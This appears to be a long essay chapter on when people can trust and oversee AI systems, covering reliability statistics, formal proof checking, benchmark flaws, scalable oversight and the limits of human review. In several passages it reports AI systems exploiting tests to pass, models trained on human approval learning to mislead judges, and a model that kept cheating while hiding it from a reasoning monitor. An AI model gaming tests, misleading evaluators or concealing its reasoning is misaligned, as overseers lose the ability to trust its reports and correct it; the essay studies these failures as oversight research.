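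A system that succeeds in a thousand trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The expected number is lower. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use a formula in which someone who starts with no idea of the success rate should expect it to be (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes. After a thousand successes, that person would expect about 1,000 failures in the next million uses.

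The rule also gives the number of trials needed to establish R3. If human experts fail once in 10,000 cases, it takes 30,000 trials without a failure to be confident that the machine fails no more often than they do. After only 1,000 such trials, its failure rate could still be thirty times theirs.

For the most dangerous uses, it would take impractically long to show by testing that a system is reliable enough. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this isn't excessive, since it still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, someone who tests a single copy will wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With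 10,000 copies, the wait is still 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different argument. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the tester knows nothing else about it, the odds are even that it will run for another t hours. The tester would therefore have to run it for a billion hours without failure to have even odds that it will run for a billion more.

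Butler and Finelli mention an exception that matters for AI. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, about 16 days of testing is enough to show that it meets the same standard. Many AI systems are closer to this than to a flight computer. A hospital, for example, could run a scan-reading program on a large archive of stored scans overnight. However, the tester also has to establish whether each answer is right, which may take longer than running the program if the task is beyond human ability.

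Repairing a system can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident in the repair except another long run without failures. They add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar one piece of software is to another, so it's unclear how much of an old version's record carries over to a new one. A company that replaces its AI model every few months faces this problem with each replacement.

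None of this shows that highly dependable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini report that the Bell telephone switches in the United States met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned how dependable the switches were by running many of them, not by testing them beforehand. People sometimes use software without proof that it is dependable. Johnson and Butler report in *Design for Validation* that the Airbus A320 was certified even though the regulator admitted that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

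*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a partial solution, which is to design the system so that the evidence engineers can obtain is enough to justify relying on it. They pair a complex main program with a backup so simple that it may well have no faults. If the main program fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the backup has any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. This helps only where a simple backup can do the essential part of the job, such as shutting down a reactor. It doesn't help with playing Go or predicting a protein's structure, because no simple program can take over those tasks.

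### Why copies fail together

R3 compares one machine with one person, but when a system is successful, many copies of it replace many people. Having a second copy check the first catches far fewer errors than one would expect from the system's measured accuracy.

Engineers have long protected machines against worn-out parts by installing spares, which works because the parts mostly wear out independently. Faults in different versions of a program are less independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and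 the next version is more likely to fail too.

To see how much this matters, take a system that fails on 1 per cent of cases.

| How failures are spread | Chance that two systems fail on the same case |
|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10,000 |
| Only on the hardest 2 per cent of cases, where each fails half the time | 1 in 200 |
| Identically, because the systems are exact copies that always give the same answer | 1 in 100 |

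An exact copy of a system adds nothing as a check on it. Modern AI models usually have some randomness in their answers, so two runs can differ, but they often fail on the same tasks. METR reports that on tasks of roughly the length at which GPT-5 succeeds half the time, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs per task would therefore produce six failures on at least a third of the tasks. If each run were an independent coin flip, that would happen on less than 2 per cent of them.

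Models from different developers are a better check, though perhaps only slightly. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using separately built versions of a program improves reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much. In Go, the ring attack worked against programs that several developers had trained in similar ways.

A thousand hospitals that install the same faulty update could all start missing the same kind of tumour at the same time. Human experts' errors aren't independent either, because they find the same cases hard, but a thousand radiologists with different training and habits are unlikely to all start making the same new mistake at once. Even if the update left the average error rate no higher than before, it could do much more harm, because patients would have nowhere else to go for a correct reading.

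### Relying on what nobody understands

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek give the best-known philosophical defence of the track-record argument in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They wrote about computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a person can be justified in believing a simulation's result if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it yields mostly correct results. The person doesn't need to understand each step, just as someone can trust their eyesight without knowing any optics.

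Durán and Formanek base reliability on four sources of evidence: tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and matches the world, checks of whether its results hold up when assumptions change, the history of similar methods, and the judgement of experts. KataGo's history was outstanding, but it would have failed a check of how it copes with unusual opponents. Their view therefore doesn't support R4 on the basis of R1 alone, and was not meant to. Like older theories of this kind, it also requires someone to decide which process to assess. KataGo is very reliable if the process is playing Go, but not if the process is playing someone who knows the ring trap.

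In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex London defends a similar position using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it helps. Medicine also has a long history of treatments that had convincing explanations but did nothing or did harm. London concludes that carefully testing whether a system is accurate serves patients better than demanding an explanation of it.

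He is right that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for reasonable reliance. But relying on unexplained drugs has been reasonable because of how they are tested and monitored, not just because they have a string of successes. At best, researchers test a drug in randomised trials on patients like those who will take it, and measure what happens to them. The tablet sold afterwards contains the same molecule as the tablet in the trial. Since a trial with a thousand patients can miss a side effect that affects one in 500, regulators keep collecting reports after approval, and doctors can stop prescribing the drug if the reports show a problem. A drug also cannot act differently because it is in a trial, whereas some AI systems may be able to.

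One of these conditions fails for antibiotics, because bacteria evolve in response to the drug. An antibiotic with decades of success can therefore stop working even though the molecule hasn't changed. Fraudsters also adapt to the filters meant to catch them, so a fraud filter's record goes out of date faster than aspirin's.

London's analogy therefore applies well to a program that reads one kind of scan, if the hospital uses the version that was tested in the trial, on similar patients, and keeps following up the results. It applies poorly to a general-purpose agent that its developer updates every few months and that people use for untested tasks. People may have less reason to rely on such an agent even if it is more capable than the scan reader.

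The stakes also affect how much reliance a clean record can support. If each success gains g, each failure loses L, and not using the machine has a value of zero, then the machine is worth using once the number of clean trials exceeds about 3(g + L)/g. This holds even if its failure rate is at the rule-of-three limit. The machine in the earlier worked example, which gains 100 or loses 200, needs about nine clean trials. A machine whose failures lose a million times what its successes gain needs about three million.

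## How people check work they could not do themselves

A thousand trials without a failure are evidence only if someone would have noticed a failure, which is often doubtful when the task is beyond human ability. The argument for trust depends on the assumption (T3) that people can verify a machine's results, meaning they can establish that a result is correct without having to produce it themselves. The argument for fear depends on the opposite assumption (F1). How much people can verify depends heavily on the task.

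### Why checking can be easier than doing

Someone who wants to write 8,051 as the product of two smaller whole numbers can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the first prime that works is the twenty-third, 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication.

Factoring a large number takes much more work than checking the factors, and the gap grows with the size of the number. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors back together in well under a second. Nobody has proved that factoring has to be slow, but much of the encryption on the internet has long depended on it being slow.

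Multiplying the factors together shows whether they are right, even if they came from a swindler or a lucky guess. With a check like this, people who only want the answer don't need to know the machine's track record or its aims.

Many questions don't have answers that are easy to check. Suppose a delivery company asks a program for a route through 200 towns that is shorter than 5,000 kilometres. If the program finds one, a clerk can check it by adding up the distances. If the program reports that no such route exists, adding up distances doesn't help, because the claim covers every possible route, and there are more of those than atoms in the observable universe. Much of what people want from capable machines, such as the best treatment or the safest design, also depends on a claim about every alternative.

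### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians use proofs to settle claims about infinitely many cases, and a reader can usually follow a proof she could never have found. Proofs that rely on computers are harder to follow. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They showed that any map needing five colours must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then checked each arrangement and found that none could occur in the smallest such map. The check took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

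The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He didn't doubt the theorem, but he thought that accepting it as proved meant changing what counts as a proof. Mathematicians can convince themselves of a traditional proof by working through all of it, but nobody could do that with the computer's part of this one. In his view, the theorem therefore rested partly on an experiment, in which a machine ran a program and gave a particular output.

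Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars with a genius among them named Simon. At first Simon proves his results in the usual way. Later he simply vouches for results too difficult for the others to follow, and they come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer has the same logical form as relying on Simon. The difference, in his view, is that we have evidence that computers are reliable, and that evidence comes from experience, not mathematics.

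Long human proofs also depend on evidence of this kind, because their readers make mistakes. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes the checking of a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced the proof in 1998. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and could only say they were 99 per cent sure it was correct. Hales then began a project to have a machine check every step, which he finished in 2014.

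Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, had already done this for the four-colour theorem in 2005. He rewrote a simplified version of the whole proof, including the part that Appel and Haken had left to their program, in the formal language of Coq, a proof assistant. Coq has a small core program, the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. Mathematicians could now rely on the kernel instead of a program written for this one theorem. The kernel is small enough for experts to inspect, and people also use it to check many other proofs. This doesn't refute Tymoczko, since the theorem still depends on a machine having run correctly, but mathematicians have to take much less on experience.

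### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems and report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42 per cent came with a complete proof in Lean, a proof assistant like Coq.

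The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated the main argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Mistakes can spread because the manuscripts build on one another. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether any procedure can tell which equations have solutions in fractions) depends on two other results from the same release, and Leech and colleagues describe both as unconfirmed.

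The model had worked on about 4,000 problems. If the 372 were its only successes, and all of them were real, it failed on more than nine in ten. These failures hardly matter for the manuscripts with a valid formal proof, because they don't make the proof any less correct. But readers of the other manuscripts need to know how often the model claims to have solved a problem when it hasn't. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

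Experts have to read the manuscripts that have no formal proof, and this has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Mathematicians may be able to check any one of these papers given enough time, but the model can write them much faster than people can read them.

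Some of the claims now have strong support. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for trickery. They also cite a replication of the check. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof puts all the zeros in question at real part 1/2, which implies the manuscript's weaker claim and so gives a second reason to believe it, but doesn't support the manuscript's own argument.

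Most of the release has had no such confirmation. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share with formal proofs at about 42 per cent. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

### What a proof checker leaves open

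If Lean's kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. That is a very strong guarantee, but it covers only the statement in the file. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, went unproved for centuries after Goldbach proposed it. If a careless author defined "prime" in the file as any whole number greater than 1, the proof would take one line, because every such even number is 2 plus something greater than 1. The kernel would accept this proof, even though it would not establish Goldbach's conjecture.

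Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Someone who knows both the subject and the formal language has to check this by reading the definitions, which is much less work than reading the proofs.

The check of Alpöge's proof was thorough. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes four tests that the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics applied. They confirmed that the statement was the right one, which was easier because it was already in the library and Alpöge had not written it. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the library's statement. Several kernels, written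 by different authors in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean has had bugs, but argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to occur in another. This argument needs some caution, because in Knight and Leveson's experiment separately written programs failed together more often than expected by chance. But a kernel has a small and exactly defined job, and two of the kernels that accepted the proof have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false one. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Sutherland put the chance of anything suspicious at "approximately zero".

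A formal proof may also differ from the paper published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, with a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. But because the two proofs differ, the fact that Lean's kernel accepted one doesn't show that the other is sound, and people who read the paper may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

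The kernel also does not explain the proofs it checks. OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically consistent. Five outside physicists checked the formal statement and were satisfied that it matched the problem, but they said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Alpöge admits he has not mastered large parts of his own proof. Within five days, a group at Anthropic had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version also passed the checks. But Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page draft guide for human readers that still rests on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove.

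This is close to what Tymoczko feared, except that the Martians had only Simon's word, while anyone with enough computing power can rerun these checks. People still lose understanding, which may not matter to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but does matter to mathematicians who hoped to use the ideas elsewhere.

### Tests that give the wrong verdict

Formal proof requires a formal statement of what people want, and few tasks outside mathematics have one. Programmers usually settle for tests, which run a program on selected inputs and compare its output with the expected output. Tests can reject good work or accept bad work, and both errors have distorted measurements of AI systems.

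SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that developers used for years to compare AI programmers. An AI system changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change solves the problem. "Verified" means that human software developers screened the problems beforehand. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution, and others checked for features that were not in the problem description.

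OpenAI's audit found unfair tests in 82 problems, or at least 16 per cent of the whole set. We can't infer the rate among the other 362 problems, because OpenAI picked the 138 it audited for their high failure rate, and unfair tests are one cause of failure. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. The benchmark therefore understated systems' ability on some problems and overstated it on others, and people who saw only the total score could not tell how large each error was.

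METR estimates an AI system's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled professional. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes got a passing score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. METR's estimate was about 11 hours, or a day and a half of a professional's work, if such runs counted as failures, and more than 270 hours, or almost seven weeks of work, if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust. It could report both because it noticed the cheating, but unnoticed cheating would have raised the score without any warning.

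Even a test that rarely accepts wrong answers becomes unreliable when a system can keep trying. Suppose a test accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers, each attempt is independent, and the system cannot solve the problem. After 50 attempts, the chance that at least one wrong answer has passed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. A more capable system can make these attempts faster and may work out which wrong answers will pass. A test that was good enough for checking human programmers' work may therefore be too weak for a machine's.

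### Work that has no cheap test

People can at least run a program to see whether it runs. But many of the tasks they would most like to hand over, such as setting a company's strategy or advising a government on schools, have effects that take years to appear. Even then, nobody can observe what would have happened under a different plan.

Suppose ordinary plans work half the time and a machine's plans work 60 per cent of the time, a valuable improvement. People would need the results of about 200 plans to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A government that adopted one such plan a year would need two centuries to collect them. People could test an adviser within a day if it gave thousands of small recommendations with quick results, such as which advertisement to show.

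When people cannot wait for the outcome, they can only judge whether the advice seems right. This can be misleading if developers also use people's judgements to train the system. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers. Training on human approval made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 on programming problems. With more time, the judges might have caught more of the errors, but more time spent reading advice on a long-term strategy cannot show people how the strategy will turn out.

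### Helping weaker judges

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let judges supervise systems more capable than they are. To test such a method, researchers need to know the right answers, which they can't know for tasks beyond anyone's ability. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this that became known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the system is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people supervise the system without help from the experts, who grade the result at the end.

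In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had participants answer exam questions outside their own fields and questions about stories they had no time to read, with the help of an unreliable chatbot. The participants did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they did without it. The result is encouraging, but it only covers systems that some human experts can still correct. If a system is better than every expert, nobody can grade the final answers.

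In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed making hard questions easier for a human to judge by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers. The method relies on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one debater presents an argument with 1,024 steps, too many for the judge to read. The opponent can point out which half contains an error, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds the judge has a single step to check.

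In their own small experiment, an image classifier that saw only 4 pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 48 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 85 per cent of the time when two debaters chose them. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debates between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges who could not read a story answered questions about it correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. But the debaters could quote the story, and a tool confirmed that their quotations were genuine, so the judges could easily check part of the evidence. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics, results were mixed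 when they compared debate with a judge who answered alone.

Debate also has a theoretical weakness, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, and each is 99.9 per cent likely to be right as far as either debater can tell. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 36 per cent. The argument is probably wrong, but the honest debater cannot point to a step that probably is, so the judge has no particular step to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate that avoids this problem. Its guarantee applies only when tiny changes in the steps' estimated probabilities would not change the conclusion, and it's unclear how many real arguments meet that condition.

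Weak-to-strong training takes a different approach and asks whether a strong system can learn the right lesson from a teacher who makes mistakes. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small model label examples, errors included, and trained a larger model on the labels. If the larger model merely copied its teacher, it would also copy the errors. They measured how far it did better than that by the performance gap recovered:

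PGR = (result − weak) / (strong − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's score, "strong" is the large model's score after training on correct labels, and "result" is the large model's score after training on the small model's labels. If these are 60, 90 and 75, the large model has recovered (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 50 per cent, of the gap.

Researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family using a teacher model at the level of the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, the student came close to the level of GPT-3.5 once they adjusted the training so that it could confidently disagree with its teacher. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, the student usually closed only about 10 per cent of the gap between its teacher's performance and its own full ability. That task is closer to what companies do when they train a chatbot to behave well, so the poor result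 is probably the more important one.

A high PGR can also sound better than it is. In the example, the large model gets 250 of 1,000 answers wrong, 150 more than it would after training on correct labels. Calculating PGR requires the correct labels, so developers could not use it to confirm success on the tasks where they would need the method most.

### When the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the supervised system becomes more capable than its overseer. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a system trying to evade it, and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(400/400)), or about 9 per cent. They had language models of different strengths play four oversight games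 to estimate how much general ability helps each side.

When a system is much more capable than its overseer, one proposal is to use a chain in which a trusted model vets a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to vet the next. The researchers who proposed this estimated how often the best such chain would succeed with a system 400 points above the first overseer.

| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
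|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in computer code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. The differences between the games matter as much as this trend, because they suggest that choosing the right task could help an overseer more than a modest gain in ability.

A chain of overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger system, helps only sometimes. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a system of equal general ability, because the game favours the overseer, and loses one point of that advantage for every point by which the system is stronger. If the system is 400 points stronger, direct oversight succeeds half the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time if they are independent. With four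 steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85 per cent of the time but the whole chain only 52 per cent, so two steps work better than one or four. Without the initial advantage, the chain makes things worse, since a single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps only 6 per cent.

These figures come from games between language models, and the ratings may not carry over to a company that supervises a real system with logs, delays and human experts. The figures also count a single missed deception as a failure. That standard is too strict for a chatbot's small mistakes but reasonable if a single backdoor could give an attacker control of a power grid.

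The check of the Riemann proof doesn't fit this pattern. Lean's kernel is far less capable than Claude in general, but it could still check Claude's work because it only has to test whether each step follows the rules, without outwitting the prover or judging how convincing it is. A wide gap in general ability therefore makes oversight hard mainly where the judge has to rely on judgement.

### Judges that share the system's mistakes

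Developers increasingly have one AI system judge another, because human judges are slow and expensive. Whether this works depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. The measure corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree just because both are usually right.

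Take two models that each get 90 per cent of four-option questions right. If they erred independently and chose wrong options at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1)/3, or 81.33 per cent of the questions. If they in fact agree on 90 per cent, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.8133)/(1 − 0.8133), or about 0.46, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. (The full measure also takes into account how much probability each model gives to each option.)

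Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. They also found that weak-to-strong training worked better when the weaker teacher and stronger student knew different things, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, AI judges will miss more errors at the same time as human judges become less able to catch them. A judge from another developer may help, but the results suggest that developers should measure how much the two models' mistakes overlap instead of assuming that they differ.

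An AI judge can also reject correct work. When Lee asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, about OpenAI's manuscripts, the response described at least one of the prominent results as a serious hallucination. That response is weak evidence about whether the result is correct, since a model that could not have found a proof may also be unable to recognise one. A formal proof would settle the disagreement without anyone having to decide which model is better at mathematics.

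Where no such proof is possible, a person or a second model can at least read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that a weaker model caught a stronger one cheating on programming tasks much more often when it could read this reasoning than when it saw only the stronger model's actions. The researchers then penalised the stronger model during training whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it.

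A developer who trains a model to have innocent-looking reasoning may lose the evidence that people read the reasoning to find. The reasoning can also become less useful if, for example, a model becomes able to do more of the work without writing it down. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

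## Whether people can still supervise and stop the system

Finding a mistake in a system's work helps little if people can no longer act on it. The argument for trust depends on the people responsible being able to correct or stop the system in time (T4), whereas a premise of the argument for fear is that people cannot correct or stop what they cannot follow (F2).

### What control requires

To stop a system, a person needs a way to act on it and enough information to know when to act. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call these causal power and epistemic access. A stop button that doesn't work gives only the appearance of causal power. Sterz and colleagues add that overseers must be able to stay attentive and carry out their decisions, and must want to prevent harm. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars all day while almost nothing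 happens may fail just because they are bored.

Supervision also takes time and skill. A supervisor has to notice a problem, work out what to do and act before the harm occurs. If that takes her 20 seconds and the system acts 50 times a second, it will have acted 1,000 times before she stops it. Wiener worried about this difference in speed. Skill affects how long each step takes and whether the supervisor chooses the right response. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition, but they write that an overseer without it is unlikely to be effective.

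On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers later tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made things worse. Knight's staff could have switched the system off at any time, but they did not know soon enough that they should, or what was causing the problem.

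A high volume of output makes a system hard to supervise even when the system itself creates no time pressure, because people cannot pay attention to everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The experts could have graded any single answer themselves, but many tried to check all 82 and found this ineffective and frustrating.

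AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, add to this load. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly while trying to do their own work. Many stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. These users can still stop the agent and could often find the information they need, but they no longer look for it.

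### When output outgrows review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company produced 3.1 times as many changes overall but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

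| Share of code changes that received | Before the increase | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total also grew, these shares imply that the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The company measured success by the number of finished changes per engineer, which reflected the extra output but not the loss of review.

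The loss of review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss outages and code that is becoming harder to maintain. Developers also undo a mistake only after someone notices it, which may take longer when fewer people read the code.

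This was one company with generous AI budgets, and its developers chose when to start using the tools, so the size of the increase due to AI is uncertain. He and colleagues' main estimate is 1.46 times, not double. The pressure on reviewers was the same whatever caused the increase. A developer could have read any one of the changes, so review can fall behind even when no single change is beyond human ability.

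Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. They point out that automation could also narrow this gap. It can free people's time for review, and AI systems leave detailed logs and can be monitored continuously in a way that human employees would not accept. But an organisation that could do more oversight may still decide it costs too much.

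People can also stop checking each output and watch for patterns instead. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting a report, from systemic oversight, in which developers look at results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. Systemic oversight is much more practical for large volumes of output. It suits work where errors do little harm or can be reversed, but it comes too late to help a patient whose report was wrong.

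### The ironies of automation

In the early 1980s, factories and power stations already had operators who mostly watched machines. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this arrangement expands some of the problems it was supposed to remove. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable try to eliminate him, she wrote, but they make errors of their own and still leave him "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate" (quoted in Inner Airmanship, *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018).

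People who supervise an automated system have to take over when it fails. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who only watches gradually becomes more like a beginner, and then has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that switching from monitoring to controlling also takes time.

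Bainbridge cited studies in which even motivated people lost concentration after about half an hour of watching a display where little happened. She added that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, its supervisor has no sound way to tell which decisions to accept. The last irony she described is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

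Later experiments support much of this. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined 18 experiments that varied how much of a task the machine did. More automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the machine worked. When it failed, people with more automation tended to do worse and were less aware of the situation. These losses were most likely once the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. A developer who wants people to be able to intervene therefore has a reason to let the machine analyse the situation but leave the choice of action to them.

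There is also some evidence that experts lose skill after they start working with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

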